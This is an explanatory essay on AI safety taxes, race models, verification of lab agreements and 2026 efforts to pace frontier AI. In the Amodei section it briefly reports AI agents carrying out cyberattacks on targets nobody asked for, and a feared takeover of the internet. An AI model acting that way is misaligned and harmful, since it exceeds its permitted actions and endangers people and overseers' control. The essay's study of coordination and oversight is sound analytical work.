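# Can powerful AI help labs and states coordinate, and would that make more investment in AI safety feasible?

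## What a safety tax is and why coordination limits it

Companies that develop advanced AI spend money on making their systems more capable and on making them safe, which here mostly means keeping them under human control. A developer's safety tax is the ratio of its safety spending to its capabilities spending. At a 10% tax, it spends 10 cents on safety for each dollar on capabilities. Although no government collects it, people call it a tax because money, computing power and researchers' time that go into safety don't go into keeping up with rivals. A developer with rivals close behind can therefore put only a limited amount into safety.

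In *AI safety tax dynamics*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) thought it plausible that powerful AI could ease this limit by making people better at coordinating. Better coordination between AI companies (often called labs) or between states might then let them accept higher safety taxes, "so long as we have the capabilities" before the required tax peaks. He makes this argument tentatively, in two bullet points of a longer post. If it is right, building coordination tools early is among the more useful things anyone could do with AI. But people who rely on the argument will reach the most dangerous stage without an agreement if it turns out to be wrong.

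The older and more common term is "alignment tax". According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it in a 2019 talk for the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap in competence between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and the most competent AI the user could have had. In the extreme case, which the LessWrong wiki entry *Alignment tax* calls "Max Tax", aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. A spending ratio is a cruder measure than Christiano's, but one can add it up across a whole industry and write it into an agreement.

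### How the required tax changes with capability

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the safety tax vary with how capable the technology is. This reconciles two conflicting ways people talk about safety. "Solving" alignment implies that spending could stop afterwards, while paying a "tax" suggests spending a constant share forever.

If developers have spent C on capabilities so far, and averting the danger at that point takes S(C) in total safety spending, the required safety tax is t(C) = S(C)/C. Some problems are once-and-done. Error-correcting codes deal with noisy signals, and fire-resistant materials still work in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. For these problems, S rises to a fixed cost K and stays there, so the tax K/C shrinks towards zero as C grows. Computer security is an ongoing problem, since each advance in the underlying infrastructure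 opens new lines of attack. For ongoing problems like this, the tax settles at a constant a if S grows in proportion to C, and keeps rising if S grows faster.

Most real problems require a mixture of one-time research and ongoing spending. Error-correcting codes reduce efficiency slightly for as long as they are used, while particular security holes often have clean fixes. The simplest mixed case is S = K + aC, which gives a tax of a + K/C. As C grows, the research term K/C shrinks, but the ongoing term a stays constant.

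The tax must start low for a technology that is harmless when weak, but that formula has it starting high. Cotton-Barratt argues that the tax usually peaks partway through a technology's development. A powerless technology needs almost no safety spending, and a fully mature one, with nothing important left to discover about it, needs only a steady running cost. In between, the technology is already dangerous but the research on making it safe is unfinished, so developers have to pay for both the research and the running cost. He allows that there could be several peaks as a technology passes through different regimes, or none above the long-run level if the safety research finishes early. For AI, he puts the peak in the period of mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning.

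Some invented figures make the shape easier to see.

| Total capabilities spending so far | Total safety spending required | Required safety tax | Safety spending per new dollar on capabilities since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 1% | – |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% | 5 cents |
| $200 billion | $80 billion | 40% | 75 cents |
| $1,000 billion | $150 billion | 15% | 9 cents |
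| $10,000 billion | $500 billion | 5% | 4 cents |

The last column matters because the tax is a ratio of running totals, so a peak of 40% understates what developers face on the way up to it. Developers who have spent only the required amount on safety by the second row must then spend 75 cents on it for every further dollar of capabilities. If they had paid 20% from the start, they would reach the second row having spent $15 billion more on safety than required. That would help, but less than the arithmetic suggests, because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, some safety work may only make sense once systems reach a certain level, and some takes time whatever the budget.

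### What makes a tax hard to pay

The feasible safety tax is the highest one that competing developers would accept, given their incentives and any agreements between them. Cotton-Barratt lists four features of the curve that determine how hard it is to keep the feasible tax above the required one, ordered by his guess at their importance.

The height of the requirement matters most obviously. If it never exceeds 0.1% of capabilities spending, the world should be able to meet it relatively easily. If it reaches a thousand times capabilities spending, developers would have to nearly stop work on capabilities, together. A sudden rise is also hard to handle. In the table, the requirement goes from 5% to 40% while capabilities spending merely doubles, so an agreement that fixed the tax at a comfortable 10% would be out of date almost immediately. If capabilities come in large jumps, nearly all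 new work may have to be safety work for a while after each jump. Duration matters because companies and governments may be more willing to make a one-off effort than a sustained one. The long-run level matters too, because even a modest permanent tax gives competitors a lasting incentive to spend less than required, and plenty of time to do so.

I would not hold anyone to that order, and neither, it seems, would he.

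 For coordination in particular, suddenness may belong at the top, since agreements take time to make and a fast-rising requirement leaves little of it.

So far the requirement has been a single line dividing safety from danger. Risk comes in degrees, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the line with contours, each showing the tax that keeps risk within a particular tolerance. Suppose that at the peak in the table, spending $80 billion on safety holds the chance of catastrophe to 1%, and spending $30 billion holds it to 5%. The 1% contour then passes through a tax of 40%, and the 5% contour through a tax of 15%. Anyone who knows what tax the world will pay can use the contours to find the resulting risk. For well-understood hazards, the contours are probably close together, because extra safety mostly means adding redundancy against accidents. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how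 hard the problem is. Two labs that agree on how much risk to accept could still disagree by a factor of ten about the tax required.

### Why rivals hold the tax down

*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) states the standard objection that a lab paying a large safety tax loses business to a lab that does not, so competition drives out expensive safety measures. Formal race models, such as the one in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, build on the same tradeoff between safety and performance. The sums are large. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of that went on serving customers, but if half of the total counted as capabilities spending, a 40% tax on that half would come to $2 billion in three months, which a rival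 could put into a better model.

Anthropic's own safety policy reflects this limit. In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy has two lists of measures. The first contains measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, such as keeping at least a specified level of protection once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The second contains measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, including making a "strong argument", at certain capability thresholds, that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote these industry-wide measures but does not commit to taking them on its own,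 although the earlier policy had presented some of them as unilateral commitments. The difference between the lists roughly indicates how far what one lab will do alone falls short of what it believes safety requires, though a company may have other reasons to prefer looser promises.

Gooen thinks the objection is much weaker if developers don't spread the tax evenly. If only 0.1% of an AI system's actions could lead to catastrophe, a lab could spend a hundred times as much on each of those actions and add only about 10% to its total costs. Companies already do something similar when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else file a request. This could lower the peak considerably, but it reduces only the cost of running AI systems safely, not the cost of learning how to do so. Gooen acknowledges that it would also fail if the danger were spread thinly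 across many tasks.

### What is different about AI

Cotton-Barratt argues that earlier AI systems can change our ability to advance AI, make it safe and coordinate over it before later, more dangerous systems arrive. For most other technologies, these abilities are largely independent of the technology itself. Better solar panels, for example, do not help anyone do research or sign treaties.

Once AI does much of the research, the amount of useful research depends on money and on how well the work has been automated. Suppose AI makes each dollar of capabilities research five times as productive and each dollar of safety research twice as productive. A problem that used to require a 10% safety tax now requires 25%, because each dollar of capabilities spending creates five times as much to make safe, while each safety dollar does only twice as much. If the two gains were swapped, the required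 tax would fall to 4%. In general, for work done after the speed-up, the required tax is the original tax multiplied by the ratio of the capabilities gain to the safety gain. Cotton-Barratt suspects that capabilities research will be easier to automate early, since good metrics for it may be easier to design.

AI can also affect coordination, which changes the feasible tax but not the required one. A coordination tool, meaning an AI system that helps parties reach, check or keep an agreement, would be worth having even if it contributed nothing to safety research. *AI tools for existential security*, which Cotton-Barratt wrote with Lizka Vaintrob in 2025, gives the example of automated negotiation that helps labs and nations find and commit to alternatives to racing.

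### Paying the tax and reducing it

In his talk, Christiano distinguishes between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. Companies and governments pay the tax when they accept the extra cost of holding a system back until it is aligned, either because someone has persuaded them individually or because they have coordinated to pay as a group. People can reduce the tax by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing the kinds of AI that are already easier to align. Cotton-Barratt's claim about coordination is about paying the tax, whereas automated safety research reduces it.

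Reducing the safety tax is the better option where it works, but it can lead labs to take more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* models a lab that responds to safety improvements by choosing more dangerous uses of AI, and under some assumptions this cancels the whole benefit. An agreement that limits how dangerous those uses can be would guard against this.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three things that help keep a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, within its safety range, the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. The first, safety progress, widens the range and makes a given level of capability cheaper to reach safely, which is Christiano's "reducing". The second, capability restraint, holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range. This is a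 form of "paying": if a lab stops capabilities spending at $100 billion but continues safety work, its ratio of safety to capabilities spending, and so its tax, rises every month. The third, risk evaluation, tracks where the frontier and the range are, which neither of Christiano's terms covers. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, it shows where the contours lie, and without it developers cannot know what tax to agree on.

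Carlsmith expects AI to help with all three. *AI for AI safety* suggests that AI systems could negotiate, identify deals that benefit both sides, and design ways to make commitments credible and easy to check. But Carlsmith also raises a serious doubt. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he calls restraint "an especially political problem". He works at Anthropic but does not speak for it in the essay. Because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, it is plausibly harder to apply large amounts of AI labour to it than to alignment research. If governments could already halt AI development but do not want to, a better negotiator would not obviously change much. Carlsmith replies that a better understanding of the risks, and a better ability to find and enforce acceptable agreements, could at least make a meaningful difference.

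Cotton-Barratt treats coordination as a central case of differential technological development, the strategy of deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc" is a related strategy that emphasises defensive, decentralised and democratic technology. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes work on protective AI applications as a version of this approach specialised to AI. The approach assumes that people have some control over the order in which technologies arrive. *AI tools for existential security* argues that general AI progress will drive many applications, but developers can bring particular ones forward. Without that control, meeting the "before the peak" condition would be a matter of luck.

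### What would have to be true

For AI to raise safety investment in the way Cotton-Barratt proposes, several things have to hold together.

1. Competition is what keeps the feasible safety tax below the required one. Developers who think the risk is negligible would turn down even a perfect agreement.
2. The obstacles to agreement are ones that AI can shift, such as conflicting beliefs about the risk, trouble finding acceptable terms, and doubts about whether the other side will comply.
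3. Coordination tools become good enough to shift them, and rivals trust the tools enough to use them.
4. Labs and governments come to rely on the tools, reach an agreement and turn it into finished safety work before the peak.
5. The extra spending buys actual safety.
6. The tools do not add more danger than they remove, for instance by speeding up capabilities along the way.

The fifth condition is easy to overlook. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a "safety budget" is a useful idea only when the developer spends it on the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they use. A developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will spend it on whatever satisfies those groups. Two governments could agree on a 40% tax and confirm that every lab had paid it in full, but much of the spending could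 go to paperwork that does little to reduce risk.

Meeting all six conditions may be hard, but most can be partly met, and doing so would still bring some of the benefit. In the invented example, tools that raised the feasible tax from 10% to 20% would leave developers at half of the strict 40% requirement, but above the 15% level at which the chance of catastrophe drops below 5%.

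## Working out how much safety investment competition permits

If developers are left to themselves, the feasible safety tax lies between two levels. The lower is the tax each developer would choose if it looked after its own interests and expected its rivals to do the same. The higher is the tax the developers would choose together if each could trust the others to stick to it. Where they end up between the two depends mostly on how well they can catch each other cheating.

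Nobody can observe either number, because both describe what companies would do in circumstances that have not arisen, so researchers have built mathematical models of races instead. These models are better at showing the direction of a factor's effect than at producing figures reliable enough to plan around.

### How information about rivals changes a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity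 between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its AI less safe. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), where no team gains by changing its safety level (if the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety). Safety is lower with more teams or more enmity. It is higher with a larger µ, because cutting safety improves a team's chances little when capability decides the race.

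Risk goes up when the teams learn more. These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the next team divided by the level of enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving enmity cuts the risk for the five teams in the top row from 60% to 20%, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

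The model assumes that the highest score always wins, which is questionable because real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the setup for two states but let the weaker one win sometimes. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a given lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, about 65% at 6, and almost always at 50.

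More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then increases a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is more dangerous for both states to know each other's capabilities or for each to know only its own. Public information can reveal that the states are far apart, which makes them compete less, or that they are close, which makes both cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer overall unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, it becomes more dangerous above a decisiveness of about 6. It is never more dangerous for states to know neither side's capability than for each to know only its own.

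They support this with historical examples. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and gave its own programme low priority. When the public launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the Americans hurried and launched a satellite four months later. Such cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they chose the examples to fit it. The cases are still relevant to coordination tools that would show labs where their rivals stand. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, which would make the race decisive and news of a close rival dangerous. Labs would be wiser to decide how to handle a close race before they learn that they are in one.

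### What happens when safety gets cheaper or compulsory

In both of those models, only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study a race in which any competitor can cause one. Each competitor buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. The paper's "safety tax" is a parameter θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%, rather than a spending ratio.

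Suppose that 1% more compute for safety raises safety by α percent, 1% more compute for performance raises performance by β percent, and 1% more performance lowers safety by θ percent. A competitor that spends 1% more on both then changes its safety by α − θβ percent. If θβ is larger than α, growth makes the competitor less safe even if it divides its spending in the same proportions. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, doubling both budgets lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%. A fixed tax set by an agreement can therefore become too low simply because the industry grows. When θβ is larger than α, more expensive compute improves safety as long as the competitors are alike, according to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*.

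Differences between competitors complicate this. Safety tends to be high when one competitor has an overwhelming lead, but it can be especially low when the lead is small, because those behind may trade safety for a chance to catch up. Helping the more careful competitor is not always wise. In the cases that *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* works through, a government that has to charge one competitor more for compute should usually charge the more safety-conscious one, because that one will give up less safety in response. The author found this surprising and was not sure why it holds, so it is a poor basis for policy. Still, it is some reason to prefer rules that bind everyone to special treatment for the lab with the best reputation.

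None of these models lets a lab respond to a safety rule by going faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three labs from the point where AI automates the engineering side of AI research to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gives 5% of its compute to safety and splits the rest between capability research and customers. Gan sets the parameters so that racing labs put 50% into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Most of those inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements.

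In Gan's model, if a rule makes every lab give 25% of its compute to safety, each lab raises its research share from 50% to 75%. The safety tax therefore rises from 10% to 33%, rather than to the 50% it would have reached had labs kept their research share the same. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%. The labs can take all their compute away from customers because the model leaves customers' payments out of their calculations. Real labs need that revenue and would probably expand research less. But an agreement on the safety tax alone would still let them expand research in response, unless it also limited speed.

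Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with the earlier results about information, which concern news about who is ahead. That news gives labs a lead to compete over, whereas sharing the discoveries themselves removes the lead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

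### A two-lab model

The following model is small enough to solve by hand. Its numbers are invented, and it is useful only for seeing how the competitive tax, the joint tax and cheating are related.

Two labs have equal budgets. Each puts a share x of its budget into capabilities and 1 − x into safety, so its safety tax is (1 − x)/x. If the rival's capabilities share is y, the lab wins the race with probability x/(x + y). The winning system is worth x, since more capable systems earn more, and it avoids disaster with probability 1 − x. Losing and disaster are both worth nothing. Multiplying these together gives the lab's payoff:

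x²(1 − x)/(x + y)

To find the competitive outcome, hold y fixed and look for the lab's best x. The logarithm of the payoff peaks in the same place as the payoff and is easier to differentiate. Setting its derivative to zero gives

2/x − 1/(1 − x) − 1/(x + y) = 0

The labs are identical, so in equilibrium y = x and the last term becomes 1/(2x). That leaves 3/(2x) = 1/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6. Each lab's safety tax is 0.4/0.6, or 67%, and its payoff is 0.36 × 0.4/1.2 = 0.12.

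If the labs instead choose together and always pick the same x, each lab's payoff becomes x(1 − x)/2, which is highest at x = 0.5. The tax rises to 100% and each lab gets 0.125. The results differ because a lab acting alone counts the chances of winning it takes from its rival as a gain. When both labs add capabilities, those gains cancel out, leaving only the extra danger and the more valuable system.

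The deal makes each lab only about 4% better off, and a lab gains more by cheating on it. If one lab keeps its capabilities spending at 0.5 of its budget, the other does best by raising its own to about 0.593, which gives it a payoff of about 0.131. The honest lab's payoff drops to 0.114, less than it would have had without the deal. To do this, the cheating lab has to move only just over 9% of its budget from safety to capabilities.

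### How good detection has to be

Suppose that verification catches a cheat with probability p, and that both labs then return to competition and get 0.12. Cheating is worth 0.131 × (1 − p) + 0.12 × p on average, and compliance is worth 0.125. Compliance is the better choice when

p > (0.1309 − 0.125)/(0.1309 − 0.12) ≈ 0.54

So the deal holds only if the detection rate exceeds about 54%. The same calculation works for deals that ask for more or less:

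| Agreed share for capabilities | Safety tax | Payoff if both comply | Payoff from cheating | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 67% | 0.120 | 0.120 | none |
| 0.55 | 82% | 0.124 | 0.125 | 28% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.125 | 0.131 | 54% |
| 0.45 | 122% | 0.124 | 0.137 | 78% |
| 0.40 | 150% | 0.120 | 0.144 | 100% |

With no verification, the feasible tax is 67%. A detection rate of 28% raises it to 82%, and a rate of 54% raises it to 100%, so verification is useful even when it is far from perfect. This is the model's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that AI can help, because AI auditors might raise the detection rate without exposing a lab's secrets.

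The 54% figure generously assumes that a lab that gets caught gained nothing before then. Suppose verification always catches a cheat eventually, but the cheat collects the higher payoff until then. If detection takes half of the agreement's life, cheating averages slightly more than 0.125 and the deal collapses, even though detection is certain. To prevent this, detection has to come within roughly the first 46% of the period. A fine worth 4% of the deal's value to a lab, by contrast, would lower the required detection rate from 54% to 37%.

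Extra labs make things somewhat worse. With n labs, the competitive tax is n/(2n − 1), which is 60% for three labs, 56% for five and never less than 50%. The joint optimum stays at 100%, so there is more to gain from coordination. If one lab's cheating ends the deal for everyone, the required detection rate rises slightly, to 57% for three labs and 59% for five. The number of labs matters far more in Gan's model, where the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four, which is a reason not to be reassured by the mild effect here.

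### Why perfect coordination may not be enough

Even the joint optimum, the best outcome for the two labs, has a 50% chance of disaster. An outsider who wanted to reduce that chance to 10% would need each lab to spend 90% of its budget on safety, a tax of 900%. No detection rate could sustain a deal at that level. Any tax above 150% leaves both labs worse off than open competition, so they would want the deal to fail. Between 100% and 150%, both labs would accept a deal proposed by a government, but neither would propose it.

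Coordination therefore raises the feasible tax only to the level the parties jointly want, which may be well below the required tax. The labs in this model want so little safety because a disaster is no worse for them than losing the race. A lab that expected a disaster to be much worse than losing would want a higher tax, both alone and in a deal. A tool that changes what labs believe about the risk could therefore raise the tax they want, which verification cannot do.

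How much the parties want to slow down also depends on who is outside the agreement. In Gan's model, three labs free to choose any common pace would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If they can delay by no more than 12 months, perhaps because a foreign rival is about a year behind, they can only reduce the chance to 47%, so even perfect agreement among American companies could leave most of the danger in place.

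### What labs spend on safety now

The clearest recent figure comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that labs publicly disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. If everything else in that total counts as capabilities, the safety tax was about 6.4%.

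Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to its filing to sell shares, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). If about two-thirds of that went to research and development, 6% of the research and development spending would be around $220 million for the quarter, excluding salaries.

The 6% figure is uncertain because, as Gan points out, it relies on best-effort labels for a single week. In the same filing, Anthropic said it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it does not yet keep the records an auditor would want. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. The share of compute therefore doesn't measure the whole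 safety effort.

Including staff costs might change the total less than one would expect, though. If a lab spends ten times as much on research compute as on researchers' pay, and devotes 6% of the compute and a fifth of the researchers to safety, its overall tax is about 8%. Compute makes up so much of the spending that even a lab with many safety researchers can have a low tax by this measure. The measure may not describe such a lab fairly, because two labs with identical safety teams could report very different taxes if one had bought more chips.

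Other published numbers measure different things. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. That amount was fixed, and has probably become a small part of the compute the company uses. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This corresponds to a tax of at least 50%, about eight times the ratio in Anthropic's week. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies by the share of their publications that concerns safety. This measure covers several labs on the same basis, but it omits unpublished research and counts every paper equally, however much work it took.

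These figures show that Anthropic's compute ratio was far below the third that some have called for, but they aren't good enough to rank the labs or to set a number in a treaty. Safety research can also improve capabilities, and outsiders find it harder to tell safety work from capabilities work than to tell training from serving customers. A lab at 6% that had to reach 10% could close much of the gap by relabelling work it already does. Any agreement on a ratio would first have to settle what counts as safety, whether the total includes serving customers, and over what period a lab must meet the ratio.

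### Confining costly measures to the riskiest tasks

A lab could reserve expensive safety measures for the few actions that could lead to catastrophe, rather than applying them to its whole operation, as assumed so far. These measures might include extra checks while the system runs, or a separate model that the lab has trained for transparency and examined much more thoroughly. Developing the next generation of models is an obvious place to use them. Labs can also redesign their work so that the critical decisions pass through only a few points.

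The cost depends on how accurately the lab can identify dangerous actions. The earlier estimate of 10% in extra costs assumed that the lab could pick out only the 0.1% of actions that are dangerous. At the same hundredfold cost per action, a cautious filter that flags 1% of all actions to be sure of catching the dangerous ones roughly doubles the total cost. A filter that flags fewer actions is cheaper but lets some dangerous ones through with no special protection. The argument is most convincing for work that a lab can recognise in advance, such as changes to its own training systems, and least convincing for an agent that could do serious harm in the middle of an ordinary task.

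Where it works, a lab gets more safety from the same money, which lowers the required tax, but competition then cancels part of the benefit. Suppose that in the two-lab model, cheaper measures change the chance of avoiding disaster from 1 − x to its square root. If the labs kept their budgets the same, that chance would rise from 40% to 63%. But each lab now does better by moving money into capabilities until x reaches 0.75, which lowers the safety tax from 67% to 33%. The chance of avoiding disaster ends up at 50%, so racing cancels more than half of the improvement. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, racing labs lose between 26% and 34% of the gain, a smaller but still substantial share.

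An agreement could prevent some of this by specifying tasks instead of the ratio. For example, labs might promise that only a few expensive, carefully vetted AI agents, perhaps government-approved, may make certain decisions in the development of new models. Each lab could still spend the rest of its budget on competing, which makes the promise easier to accept than a high tax. Inspectors would also have a few specific processes to check, and a lab couldn't satisfy the inspectors by reclassifying its spending.

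## Identifying what stops labs and states from agreeing

Rivals often fail to make deals that would leave all of them better off. The political scientist James Fearon studied war as an example of this failure in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and money, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself. The first state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the second 40 − 10 = 30, so both do better with any settlement that gives the first state between 50 and 70. In the two-lab model, open competition takes the place of war, and both labs prefer any joint safety tax between 67% and 150% to open competition.

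Fearon asked why rational leaders would fail to settle within such a range. One answer is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose the first state might be stronger than the second knows, with an 80% chance of winning. A strong state would refuse anything under 70, while a weak one would accept 50 but claim to be strong. If the second state offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If it offers 50, it keeps 50 when the first state is weak, but ends up in a war worth only 10 to it when the first state is strong. The low offer is better on average whenever the chance of a strong opponent is below 50%. A rational state may therefore make the low offer and end up in a war that neither side wanted.

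Fearon's other main answer is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. If one side is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise not to demand better terms later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. He also considered disputes over things that states can't divide, but found this explanation less convincing, because states can usually add a payment or a concession on something else.

His argument treats states as single actors that no court can punish, and he holds that rational leaders with the same information would agree about their chances. These assumptions fit AI less well. Researchers who have read the same papers disagree widely about the risk, companies have to obey competition law, and governments contain factions that want different things. A list of obstacles to agreement on AI therefore needs more entries.

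| Obstacle | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|
| Disagreement about the risk | Parties with the same evidence want very different safety taxes |
| Private information | Parties hide or exaggerate their position, and rivals discount what they say |
| Difficulty finding terms | Parties support a deal in principle but have not defined its limits |
| Inability to verify | The terms are clear, but nobody can see whether the others follow them |
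| Inability to commit | Everyone complies today, but expects someone to stop once it pays to |
| Legal barriers | Parties would sign, but signing could break the law |
| Lack of political will | The people with the power to act do not want the deal |

Several of these obstacles usually apply at once, and removing one may only expose the next. In the second half of 2026, labs and governments tried several times to coordinate, and different obstacles limited each attempt.

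### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

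The signatories agreed that the option of slowing down should exist, but not that anyone should use it, and the statement is not binding. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and this may be its main value. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Before July, a worried researcher at one lab could only guess how many people at rival labs felt the same way. The statement made some of this information public, although most of the signatories do not control a budget.

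It did less to address disagreement over the risk. The think tank IFP assessed the employees' argument and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but found that it is less well understood how much this would speed up AI and how dangerous that would be. IFP still considered some preparation worthwhile. But two people who both expect AI to take over AI research soon could accept this assessment and still want very different safety taxes.

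### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July statement and argued that labs should slow down. Amodei argued this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that delaying critical capabilities by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent that time on alignment.

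Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other companies and on governments. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and that governments would have difficulty verifying each other's compliance.

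Embedded evaluators are meant to address the problems of private information and verification inside a lab. They check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. In the two-lab model, the cheating lab moved just over 9% of its budget from safety to capabilities. Someone who only tests finished models would probably miss that shift, but someone who sits in on planning meetings has a much better chance of noticing it.

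But evaluators at one lab do little for coordination. If only Anthropic admits them, its rivals learn whether it keeps its promises, but Anthropic learns nothing about its rivals and has no new reason to accept a higher safety tax. Amodei therefore called on governments to require the other companies to admit evaluators too.

Some critics also doubt that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks accept supervisors only because governments require them to, under threat of heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so assessors who earn a fraction of that will eventually apply for jobs there, and assessors who earn as much will probably depend on the industry's own funders. Karpf compared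 their position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

Access that a lab can revoke is weaker than access that the law guarantees. It still has some value if the public would find out about a revocation, because rivals and regulators would take it as a warning. Assessors' pay is a harder problem. A levy on all labs, distributed by a public body, would stop any one lab from setting its own assessors' salaries, but it wouldn't stop those assessors from leaving for better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect.

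### What the other labs agreed to

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

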